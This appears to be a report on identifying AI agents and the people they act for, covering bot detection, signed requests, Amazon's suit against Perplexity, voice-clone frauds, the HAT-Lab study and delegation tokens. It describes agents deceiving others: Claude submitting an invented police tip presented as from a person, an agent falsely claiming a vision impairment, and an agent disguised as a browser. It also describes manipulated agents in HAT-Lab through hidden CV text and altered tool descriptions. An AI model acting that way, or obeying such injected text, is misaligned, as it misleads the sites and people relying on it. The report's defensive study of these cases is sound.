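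The update is good evidence that one operator managed the browsers, but it doesn't identify the operator, since a large employer can also update its staff's computers together. The new agent is a much better explanation because an employer's staff would have no reason to start visiting the carrier the day after the agent launched. The method is limited as a defence because the site has to wait for an update, the operator can avoid detection by spreading its updates over two weeks, and the site learns nothing from a single visit by an up-to-date browser.

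The carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring, after more than 270,000 transactions had scored as automated but not malicious. That seems reasonable, because the customers had apparently asked for the help. But the case shows that multi-factor authentication does not distinguish agents from people, because a customer who wants an agent to log in can supply the second factor.

### Judging visitors by what they do

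Cequence advises sites to ignore the name a visitor gives and watch what it does during the session. A visitor that only ever opens the sign-in page and always fails to sign in is abusing the site, whoever it is. Pogorelec reports that Cequence also advises sites to save extra checks for payments and for changes to a payee or to who controls an account. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits from mid-October, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products, so most agents would rarely meet these checks. About one visit in seven went further, for example to buy something or manage an account.

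This would have worked at the marketplace, where the pattern was extreme. A credential-stuffing operation with fresher passwords would sometimes succeed, so a site should look for a high failure rate rather than wait until every login fails. Behaviour is less informative at the telecom carrier. A thief who has tricked a customer out of a password and a one-time code may, like the customer's agent, sign in from an unfamiliar machine and look at the bills. The thief may behave differently only when ordering a phone to a new address. An extra check at that point protects the customer only if it shows them the order and the address. Otherwise, a customer used to passing codes to an agent might pass on another.

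Cequence also reports that behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts at a global consumer brand in 31 days. It says about 82% of them, or some 2.9 million, looked too human for conventional bot detection to flag. Cequence sells this kind of defence and does not name the brand, so the figures are weak evidence of how well behavioural analysis would work elsewhere. The case against trusting names follows from how web requests work and does not depend on these figures.

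### Why the name in a request proves nothing

When a browser or other program requests a page from a website, it normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text meant to identify the program. ("User agent" is an old term for any program that fetches web pages for a user and has nothing to do with AI.) The program's developer can write anything in this string, just as anyone on Discord could choose the display name "Chris" in Ash's case.

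Attackers can gain from using a false name when a site gives certain visitors special treatment. A shop that wants business from AI agents may exempt them from its bot defences. If it recognises them by name alone, anyone who copies the name is exempt too. TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind* warns that a false "ChatGPT-User" string can turn a site's list of approved visitors "into an attack surface". DataDome, which sells bot defences, counted 7.9 billion requests from AI agents across its network in January and February 2026.

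Many sites also check the network address that a request comes from, which is much harder to fake than a name. Cequence (2026) describes checking both as the recommended way to recognise good bots, but also reports an attack that defeated it. Somebody copied a site's pages by having Google Translate fetch them. The requests had Google Translate's name and came from Google's network, so both checks correctly identified the sender. The mistake was to assume that the service was fetching pages for a harmless user. This is another confused deputy, and the site could not block it by name and address without also blocking everyone who wanted a translation.

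### How signed requests work

A visitor can prove more by signing its requests cryptographically. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a working group called Web Bot Auth is preparing a standard for this. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a method that has four steps:

1. The operator of an agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a fixed location on its own web domain.
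2. The agent signs each request with the private key and adds a line, called Signature-Agent, that shows where to find the public one.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature matches, the site knows that the request came from someone who holds the private key belonging to that domain.

The signature covers the site's address and has an expiry time, so a dishonest shop that receives a signed request can't reuse it to pose as the agent at a bank.

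Meunier works for Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google. Their June 2026 draft replaced *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, a March version that had no formal standing at the IETF. The blog post *web-bot-auth* gives April 30, 2026 as the working group's target for submitting its specifications, so the work is behind schedule.

Some companies are already using signatures before the standard is finished. Cloudflare checks them for the sites it serves, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025. An Amazon employee contributed to a companion draft on registries of signing agents. But sites still can't treat unsigned requests as suspicious, since people's browsers and many honest bots don't sign requests this way.

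### What a signature leaves open

The table applies a signature check to the visitors described so far.

| Visitor | What it appears to be | What a signature check would show |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers at the marketplace | A popular AI agent | No valid signature, which exposes them if the real agent always signs |
| Agent at the telecom carrier | A person's desktop browser | No signature, just as for a person |
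| Copier working through Google Translate | Google's service | A valid signature, if Google signed these requests |
| Dana's assistant, if its operator signs | An agent from that operator | A valid signature, but nothing about Dana |

Signed requests would solve the marketplace's problem only if the agent's operator signed every request. Otherwise, the site could not safely reject unsigned visits that use the agent's name. Signing would not solve the carrier's problem, because it lets an honest operator prove its identity but does not make a secretive one disclose that it is running an agent.

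A valid signature also doesn't show that the operator is honest. An attacker can register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, just as a dishonest agent can sign its own agent card. The signature only lets the site recognise a returning operator, so it doesn't help the site block an attacker until after the first offence.

The last row matters most to a shop or a bank. A signature can show which company runs the assistant, but not whether Dana sent it, what she allowed it to buy, or whether a hostile web page has since redirected it. This helps her privacy, since sites can't recognise her across visits from the signature alone. A site that needs to know about Dana must rely on her login or a separate credential that ties the agent to her.

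### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity did not want Amazon to recognise its agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. According to a court's description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The visits to Amazon therefore come from the user's own computer.

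According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its Assistant. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies had agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by Perplexity's AI, and that Perplexity resumed it by disguising the agent as the Chrome browser.

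Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an agent and in breach of Amazon's terms. Perplexity answered that an agent shopping for a person acts no differently from that person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

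Perplexity is defending what OAuth calls impersonation, in which Amazon's records would show only that the customer bought a kettle. Amazon wants delegation, in which the records would show that Comet's Assistant bought it for the customer.

The courts have so far dealt with a narrower issue, which is who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops:

- On March 9, 2026, a district court sided with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, the court thought Amazon's refusal mattered even if customers had given the Assistant permission.
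- On March 17, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had put the order on hold before it took effect.
- On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out.
- On September 10, it rejected a further attempt by Amazon to block the Assistant.
- On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, where the case continues.

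The August opinion calls the Assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On that view, the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so the hacking claim against Perplexity probably fails. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people who use agents into criminals, and that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

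The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and the facts before them, so it does not give agents a right to hide their identity. They noted that Amazon may still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, points out that this leaves customers exposed to legal claims. That would be an odd result, because customers can't control how Comet identifies itself to websites.

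Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at how agent makers help their users, since at some undefined point the maker becomes the responsible party. This may be why the facts about Perplexity's servers matter to Amazon. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that the facts about its own servers contradicted. Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

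### Whether agents should have to identify themselves

Amazon began blocking Muse, a personal agent from Meta, the evening before it filed the amended complaint. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords, which are kept in secure storage. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, said companies offering to buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

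Amazon showed Muse's users a warning even though, according to Amazon, the agent doesn't identify itself. Large shops can evidently recognise some agents by other signs, though relying on those signs risks turning away people whose browsers look unusual. Small shops probably can't recognise agents this way, so they would gain more than Amazon from a rule requiring agents to identify themselves.

There are good reasons for such a duty. A site that knows it is dealing with an agent can limit how fast the agent works, ask the customer to confirm a large order and trace a fault to its source. The comparison with an ordinary browser is also weaker than Perplexity suggests, because an ordinary browser does not need to send pictures of a customer's account pages to another company's servers to work out where to click. A shop has a fair interest in knowing when an agent does this.

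The main objection is that sites can use disclosure to block agents for commercial reasons. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, but a customer may see that as a benefit. If a dominant shop may refuse any agent that identifies itself, only disguised agents keep their access, and operators learn to disguise them. Groups other than shops also have an interest in the outcome. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and three other organisations filed a brief supporting Perplexity, and the News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed one supporting Amazon.

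Whether an agent must identify itself and whether a site must admit it are therefore separate questions, though the lawsuit combines them. A duty to disclose seems justified, but operators are unlikely to comply willingly unless there are also limits on when a site may refuse a customer's agent. Signed requests can't settle this, because they would give Amazon the certainty about an agent's identity that Perplexity declined to provide. They would also be awkward to implement for Comet, which runs in the user's browser. An agent on its operator's servers can keep its signing key there, but Perplexity would have to either put a key on every user's computer, where someone could copy it, or have its servers sign each request the browser sends.

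### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Even an operator that favours openness can lose track of what its agent tells a website. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

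According to a police statement quoted in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026), Claude presented invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". The statement leaves open whether Claude wrote that it was human or just filled in a form that only people were expected to use. The effect on a detective would be the same, since anyone reading a tip about a murder would assume it came from a person. But the difference matters for prevention, because training a model never to claim to be human would stop an explicit lie but might not stop the model from failing to disclose that it is an AI.

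The site's filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, more than ten weeks later. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or on October 8, according to Landymore. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. Anthropic considers the cases it found much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier, and says they had minimal impact. That is a fair description of this tip, which a spam filter caught. But it is a weaker guide to the risk, because the filter belonged to the police and Anthropic had no control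 over it.

This case is hard to classify under frameworks that assume an attacker. OWASP's T9 and ATFAA's T6 both describe someone exploiting an identity, but nobody was attacking anything here. OWASP's T7, on misaligned and deceptive behaviour, is the closest match, as it was for the agent that claimed a vision impairment. It fits imperfectly because that agent lied to get past an obstacle, whereas Claude had instructions to make up tasks and perform them on whatever page came up. Much of the fault lay in the test, which let a model submit forms to real organisations.

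This case is easier to classify under STRIDE, because its classes describe what happens to a system and do not require a motive. The police site received a false claim about who was writing, which is spoofing. The usual remedy is authentication, but requiring proof of identity on a murder tip line would drive away frightened witnesses.

Anthropic could have prevented the tip by putting a fixed program between Claude and the web that let it read pages and fill in forms but blocked the final submission. A signed request would not have prevented the tip, but it could have shortened the delay, because the police would have had the operator's name in July and could have asked Anthropic what its agent was doing on their site.

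## Cloned voices and people's trust in AI agents

A detective reading the false tip in Philadelphia would have assumed that a person had written it. People assume more on the telephone, where a familiar voice seems to identify a particular person. Software can now copy such a voice from a short recording, and criminals have used copies to steal tens of millions of euros. In the best-known cases, the criminals seem to have done the talking themselves, but an AI agent could do it for them. People also too readily trust agents that don't hide that they are AI.

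### How software copies a voice

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) outlines the two steps that voice cloning usually takes. First, an encoder network reduces a recording of the target to a compact description of the voice. Then a decoder network applies that description to new speech. The words can come from typed text or from a recording of someone else, whose voice the decoder replaces with the target's.

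A few seconds of audio may be enough to clone a voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* cites an experiment in which three seconds produced an 85% match with the original speaker. That result doesn't show that a clone would fool the speaker's colleagues, but few executives could keep three seconds of their speech off the internet. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) lists interviews, conferences and company videos as places where criminals can find recordings.

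Having a cloned voice read typed text works well for a voicemail, because the attacker can write and check the message in advance. A live call is harder because the target may ask questions. The attacker can answer them by speaking into a microphone while software changes the voice, but this requires one criminal for each call.

A conversational agent removes that limit. One program turns the target's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech program reads it out in the cloned voice. A single operator could run hundreds of these calls at once, and the agent could answer unexpected questions in each. Criminals who must spend an hour talking to each target will probably choose someone senior, such as a bank's chairman, but with software they could also try every clerk in the accounts department.

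Criminals in Italy already do something like this over text. OECD's *AI-Powered Chatbots Used in Sophisticated Investment Scams on Messaging Apps in Italy* (2026) describes chatbots on WhatsApp and Telegram that conduct thousands of conversations at once to draw people into fake investments. The OECD text is a machine-written summary of a warning from Codacons, an Italian consumer group, so it is weak evidence of the scale.

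### From Arup to Fideuram

The engineering company Arup lost HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to fraud in early 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong finance department was suspicious of a phishing message, but then joined a video call with the chief financial officer and several other people who "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized" (CNN, quoted in Dezeen). According to Business Insider India, police told the broadcaster RTHK that everyone else on the call was a deepfake made from public video and audio. The employee sent the money in 15 transfers, Fortune (2024) reported, and discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters.

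The South China Morning Post reported that Hong Kong police had not seen a fake video conference used in this kind of fraud before. Nothing in the police's account suggests that an AI agent ran the meeting.

The impersonation of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, relied on messages rather than live conversation. In mid-June 2025, an unknown person opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers and a US governor. At least two received voicemails, which Goldman (2025) describes as AI-generated imitations of Rubio's voice, and one received a text message. The department warned its diplomats that impostors might be imitating other officials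 (Fortune, 2025).

A voicemail requires only a script and a program to read it, so there is no reason to think an agent was involved. The display name probably helped as much as the voice did. Signal users choose their own display names, so one that looks like a government email address doesn't prove who the sender is. A stranger took over the agent Ash in a similar way, by using the name "Chris".

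The best-documented case of 2026 is the theft of €95 million from Fideuram, an Italian private bank. In February its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of the parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. According to Il Post, which relies on the newspaper Corriere della Sera, the message mentioned technical problems that kept Intesa from acting itself. Then a caller confirmed the request in the voice of a senior lawyer Molesini knew personally. Emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account numbers, and Molesini told his finance department to pay.

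Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) quotes two unnamed sources who said about €53 million had been recovered and €36 million was missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. Both banks declined to comment. The sources said callers used AI to copy the lawyer's voice, so people apparently conducted the conversation. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports two further frauds against Italian banks, of €24 million and €2 million.

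In an indictment unsealed in November 2026, US prosecutors accuse three men of using a similar method to take more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the men allegedly used AI to mimic a chief executive's voice or image in calls with an employee, then sent the employee to lawyers whom they also impersonated. *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) reports that one defendant allegedly played British lawyers while "reading from a handwritten script". If that is true, a person was talking and software at most changed how he sounded. Lawyers for another defendant say he had no involvement.

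At Arup, at Fideuram and in the American case, the attackers used a second false identity to support the first. Agreement between two sources is evidence only if they are independent, and here one group controlled both. But a target who hears a chief executive and a lawyer agree will reasonably feel safer than one who hears only from the chief executive. An attacker who fills a vote with copies of one agent exploits the same mistaken assumption that the sources are independent.

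### How well people recognise a clone

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a study by Barrington and colleagues (2025) that tested listeners on voice clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person in about 80% of trials. When judging whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes from this and other recent studies that people can't reliably detect AI-generated voices unaided.

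Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, found a less alarming result on the first question. They collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings of 100 public figures and decided whether each pair came from one person. The recordings included real speech, clones, and blends of two people's voices. When a pair consisted of a clone and a real recording of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person in 59% of responses, well below the 80% in the earlier study. The speakers and the design differed, so neither number is a fixed rate for human listeners.

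A success rate of 59% would still be enough for an attacker who can call many people. The listeners also had an advantage over someone at work because they knew their task was to compare voices, while Molesini was expecting to discuss a transaction. But a person who knows the speaker well may notice oddities that a stranger would miss. Molesini knew the lawyer and that didn't protect him, though one case can't show how much familiarity helps.

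AI voices seem even harder to detect in scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some AI-generated and others recorded by humans. Their mean accuracy was below chance, and they often mistook AI clips for human ones and human clips for AI. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current software can imitate. Advice to listen for a robotic tone may therefore lead people to trust a fluent clone and doubt a nervous colleague.

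Tests that gave listeners more information produced clearer results. In a 2024 study by Groh and colleagues of political speeches, which *The Voiceprint Fallacy* also cites, participants correctly identified text-to-speech deepfakes in about 72% of observations. Listeners can compare the claims in a speech with what the politician usually says. An urgent payment request gives them less to compare, especially when the amount is ordinary. Fideuram manages about €450 billion, and Il Post describes a transfer of nearly €100 million as normal for this type of transaction.

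### What a 5% error rate means

Companies can instead use software to detect cloned voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* mentions a comparison that found that people and machine detectors have overlapping strengths and weaknesses, which is a reason not to treat a detector as an entirely independent check on a human listener. Detectors are also trained on examples, so good results on known cloning programs may not carry over to a new program or to speech compressed by a phone line.

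Such a detector has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of cloned voices it passes as genuine, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine voices it flags as clones. The detector scores each call, and its operator chooses the score at which it raises an alarm. A stricter setting reduces false acceptances but produces more false rejections. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the two are equal. It makes detectors easy to compare, though a bank might well choose a different setting for its own calls.

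Suppose a company receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them made with cloned voices, and its detector has an equal error rate of 5%. These figures are invented.

| | Flagged as cloned | Passed as genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned calls | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine calls | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

The detector catches 95% of the clones, yet only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are correct, or about one in 54. The reason is that genuine calls are so much more common. If *p* is the share of calls that are cloned, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

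*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*].

To make half of the alarms correct while still catching 95 clones, the company would have to reduce the false rejection rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

It would do better to change which calls it checks. If only 500 of the calls ask for a payment to a new account, and all 100 clones are among them, the same detector would raise 95 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so about 83% of its alarms would be correct.

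But with so few calls, the company hardly needs the detector. If checking a request by phone takes five minutes, staff could check all 500 in about 42 hours. Following up the 5,090 alarms in the first example would take about 424 hours, and staff would still miss five clones, any one of which could be as expensive as Fideuram's.

### Calls, codes and second channels

The easiest of these checks is to hang up and call the supposed speaker back. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, recommends that people place the call themselves. This works even if the cloned voice is convincing, because the employee relies on the number rather than the voice. Attackers can fake the number an incoming call displays, but a call to the chief executive's real number will normally reach the chief executive.

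The number used for a call-back has to come from the company's own records. In the American case, the fake chief executive told employees which lawyer to contact, so an employee who called that lawyer reached another member of the group. The alleged fraudsters also asked employees to sign a non-disclosure agreement first. If nobody could waive call-backs, however confidential the matter, employees would not have to choose between keeping a secret and checking the request. Calling back can still fail if a thief has taken over the real phone line, so very large payments should require an additional check.

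A company might ask for approval over a second channel, such as an app on a registered phone that shows the payee and the amount. The request has to go to the person whose identity is in doubt. Molesini would probably have approved the Fideuram payments in any app, because he believed they were genuine, and the finance department acted on his word. The chief executive of Intesa would have refused, since he had never asked for the money. Similarly, if Dana's assistant reports a phone call in which her director ordered a payment, the director should confirm it from his own device.

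Families have less equipment. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports the advice of a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion. The professor thinks every family needs a safe word because a familiar voice lowers people's defences. A safe word is a shared secret, so it can help confirm a caller's identity when the voice can't. But a frightened parent may forget to ask for it or may say it first, and a company with thousands of employees couldn't keep one word secret for long.

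Technical checks on the audio fall into two groups. Presentation-attack detection checks for fake audio played to the microphone, for example through a loudspeaker. Injection-attack detection checks for audio that software feeds into the call without using a microphone. A bank can attempt both inside its own app, where it has some control over how the phone records sound. It can do much less when a customer calls from an ordinary line, because it receives only the resulting audio. Neither check would have been available to Molesini, whose caller used a channel that Fideuram didn't run.

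Some organisations also log people in by comparing a caller's voice with a stored sample. A good clone defeats this check because it is made to match the sample. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* makes a more basic objection, that voices are not unique imprints. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, start from the principle that biometric traits are not secrets, so they accept a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or a security key. A voice alone is therefore not enough, however accurate the comparison. The rule also limits plans to have people authorise their agents by face or fingerprint.

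Under this rule, an attacker with a perfect clone of Dana's voice would still need her phone. The rule doesn't protect her when the device and the assistant are both genuine but the assistant gives her false information.

### HAT-Lab

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied that error. They built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), where people do realistic office work with an agent that an attacker has already manipulated. The agents communicate in writing, so the study is relevant to trust in agents generally but doesn't test voices.

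The design starts from three "trust boundaries", which here are things that users take for granted about an agent:

- Perception: the agent works from authentic information. Five scenarios break this, including one in which hidden text in a CV changes the ranking of job candidates.
- Memory: the agent keeps its stored knowledge accurate and its tasks separate. Three scenarios break this. In one, a secretary agent leaks private information from an unrelated task.
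- Action: the agent's tools do what they should. In the one scenario of this kind, an altered tool description makes a travel agent inflate a competitor's price.

The 303 participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. Each did three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes and was told to concentrate on the work. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed anything unusual, and Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Each participant received one of three kinds of warning.

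| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start of the session | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside each of the agent's answers | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupts the work when output looks suspicious | 25.0% |

Before the experiment, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but even with an alert on the screen, people missed three-quarters of the attacks. Even fewer could say what was wrong, with only 2.7% correctly describing the attack after the opening notice and apparently 17.2% after an interrupting alert.

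The comparison between warnings is less reliable than the general finding. Li and colleagues describe three random groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. Only the table's group sizes reproduce the reported overall rate of 14.1%. Random assignment would hardly ever produce groups that uneven. If assignment wasn't random, differences between the people in each group could explain part of the difference in results between warnings.

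Every scenario also contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how often people would report something unusual when nothing was wrong. An alert that calls an answer suspicious prompts more people to say afterwards that they noticed something. The rise in correct descriptions is better evidence that alerts help, because calling an answer suspicious wouldn't tell participants how the attack worked. In practice, a company's software would also have to recognise suspicious output before it could warn anybody about it.

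The alerts seem to have helped more when people could easily check the answer. With an alert, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task and from 6.3% to 40% in a task about cover letters. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. These samples are small. Sixty people each did three of nine tasks, which gives about 20 people per task, so 15% is about three people. The pattern is still plausible, because a reader can see at a glance that a letter is odd, whereas a traveller has to look up other prices.

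For Dana's invoice, this suggests an alert that shows the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side, with the old one taken from the company's records. An alert that said only "This payment may be risky" would leave her to do the checking herself. A spoken assistant would probably make the check harder, since two account numbers are easier to compare on a screen than by ear.

People who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert often reported that they trusted the agent more than before. One said the alerts had improved "my overall sense of safety". They took the warning as proof that someone was handling security. In a task where an agent recommended a malicious software package, no IT professionals noticed the attack, compared with 8.1% of other users. Li and colleagues think these professionals judged the quality of the agent's work and assumed that nobody had tampered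 with how it was produced.

They found practice more promising. Among participants who had the two stronger warnings and noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more careful in future. People don't always act on such intentions, and nobody tested these participants again, so a company that trains its staff this way should repeat the exercise some weeks later.

The study also helps to assess ATFAA's T7, manipulation of people's trust in an agent, which Narajala and Narayan rated as extremely hard to detect and very likely. HAT-Lab supports the first rating. It provides no evidence for or against the second, because Li and colleagues used attacks that they knew would work, with a success rate of 98.9% on GPT-4o. A current model might resist more of these attacks, so fewer would reach the user, but the user would be no better at noticing those that did.

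### Where voice fits in the frameworks

None of the three main frameworks gives cloned voices their own category. No threat title in OWASP's list of seventeen or ATFAA's list of nine mentions them, and the nearest entry in Huang's list for MAESTRO, agent impersonation, is about posing as an agent. To classify a cloned-voice attack, an analyst first has to work out who is speaking to whom.

| Speaker and listener | Example | Closest category | Most useful control |
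|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal to person | The call to Fideuram's chairman | Spoofing in STRIDE | Call back on a known number |
| Criminal's agent to person | Software phones Dana in her director's voice | Spoofing in STRIDE | Call back on a known number |
| Criminal to a company's agent | A caller with Dana's voice orders a payment | OWASP's T9; ATFAA's T6 | Identify the caller by a credential, not by voice |
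| A company's agent to its own user | A manipulated assistant persuades Dana to pay | OWASP's T15 and ASI09; ATFAA's T7 | Show the payee outside the agent |

The first two rows have the same category and the same control, although only the second involves an AI agent. Whether a person or a program is choosing the words makes no difference to Dana during the call, but it affects how many such calls her company should expect. A broad reading of OWASP's T9 could cover both rows, since it includes attackers who impersonate users. But its countermeasures, in Playbook 4, deal with the credentials and privileges of a company's own systems, and a telephone call between two people involves none of those.

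The frameworks fit the third row well. A voice assistant that recognises its owner by sound makes the same error as Ash, which accepted a display name as proof of identity, and ServiceNow's platform, which accepted an email address. It too needs ordinary code that checks a credential before the language model receives the request.

OWASP's T15, human manipulation, fits the last row, where the company's own agent persuades the victim. People can easily misapply it to every fraud in which somebody talks a victim into paying. A security team that applied it to Fideuram would restrict an agent's tools and filter its answers, when the bank needed a rule about telephone calls.

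## Credentials that tie an agent to the person it acts for

A bank that does not rely on voices or names needs other evidence that Dana's assistant is acting for Dana. It can use a delegation credential, which is a signed statement, usually an access token, that names the person, the agent and what the agent may do for that person. RFC 8693 defines the basic fields. Researchers proposed several additions in 2026, including a scan of the person's face, a public record of who owns the agent, and evidence of which model it runs.

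### The fields of a delegation token

Suppose the finance agent has to save Dana's 4,200-euro payment as a draft at the bank for her to approve later. The assistant needs a token to show the finance agent, and the finance agent needs a different one to show the bank. The company's authorization server issues both.

| Field | Assistant's token | Finance agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| `iss`, the issuer | The company's server | The company's server |
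| `sub`, the person | Dana | Dana |
| `act`, the agent acting for her | The assistant | The finance agent, with the assistant listed inside as an earlier actor |
| `aud`, the audience that may accept the token | The finance agent | The bank's payment service |
| `scope`, the permitted actions | Prepare a payment | Save a draft payment |
| Spending limit | 4,200 euros | 4,200 euros |
| `exp`, the expiry time | 10:05 | 10:05 |
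| `cnf`, the key the holder must use | The assistant's key | The finance agent's key |

RFC 8693 has no field for a spending limit, so the company and the bank would have to agree on one. The `cnf` field comes from a separate standard.

Software makers also fill in the standard fields in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules that separate the person, the agent and the registered software. The last two are easy to confuse, but if a thousand customers run the same assistant product under one registration, the registration does not show which customer's assistant is calling. The proposal is an individual's draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

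### One hand-off, step by step

1. The assistant sends its request and its token to the finance agent, which checks the signature, the audience and the expiry time.
2. The finance agent sends that token to the authorization server, along with one that represents itself, and asks for a token for the bank.
3. The server checks that the finance agent may take over the task. The assistant's token can include a field for this, `may_act`, which names who may become the next actor.
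4. The server issues the new token, with the finance agent as the current actor.
5. The bank checks the new token and saves the draft.

The token lists earlier actors only for the record. Under the rules that Jones and colleagues set out, the bank must decide on access using only the token's main fields and the current actor. It may not refuse the request because an earlier agent in the chain seems unreliable, for example because that agent has been reading strangers' email. To guard against that, the company has to restrict one of the main fields, as it does here by permitting only drafts.

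The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens. If the company cancels the assistant's token at 10:01, the finance agent's token may still work until 10:05.

The next table shows what happens if someone misuses the finance agent's token.

| Misuse | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| An attacker changes the limit to 42,000 euros | The issuer's signature, which no longer matches the contents |
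| An attacker presents the token to the payroll service | Audience |
| The finance agent tries to release a payment | Scope |
| Anyone uses the token at 10:20 | Expiry |
| A thief copies the token and presents it to the bank at 10:02 | Proof of possession, if the bank requires it; otherwise none |
| The finance agent drafts a payment of 4,000 euros to a different supplier | None |

The last row is a different task with the same audience and scope and a smaller amount. The finance agent could also draft ten payments of 4,200 euros, because a token does not keep a running total. To prevent this, the bank would have to keep the total itself or accept each token only once.

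### Proof of possession

Proof of possession ties a token to a secret key, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key.

The finance agent creates a pair of keys and gives the public one to the authorization server, which records it, or a fingerprint of it, in the token's `cnf` field. The agent signs a short proof with the private key for each request to the bank, and the bank checks the proof against the key identified in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot sign a new proof without the private key. If each proof includes the time and a number that the bank accepts only once, the thief can't reuse an old proof either.

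This also prevents agents from passing tokens along a chain. The finance agent cannot use the assistant's token at the bank because it doesn't have the assistant's key. It has to request its own token, and the authorization server then records the hand-off.

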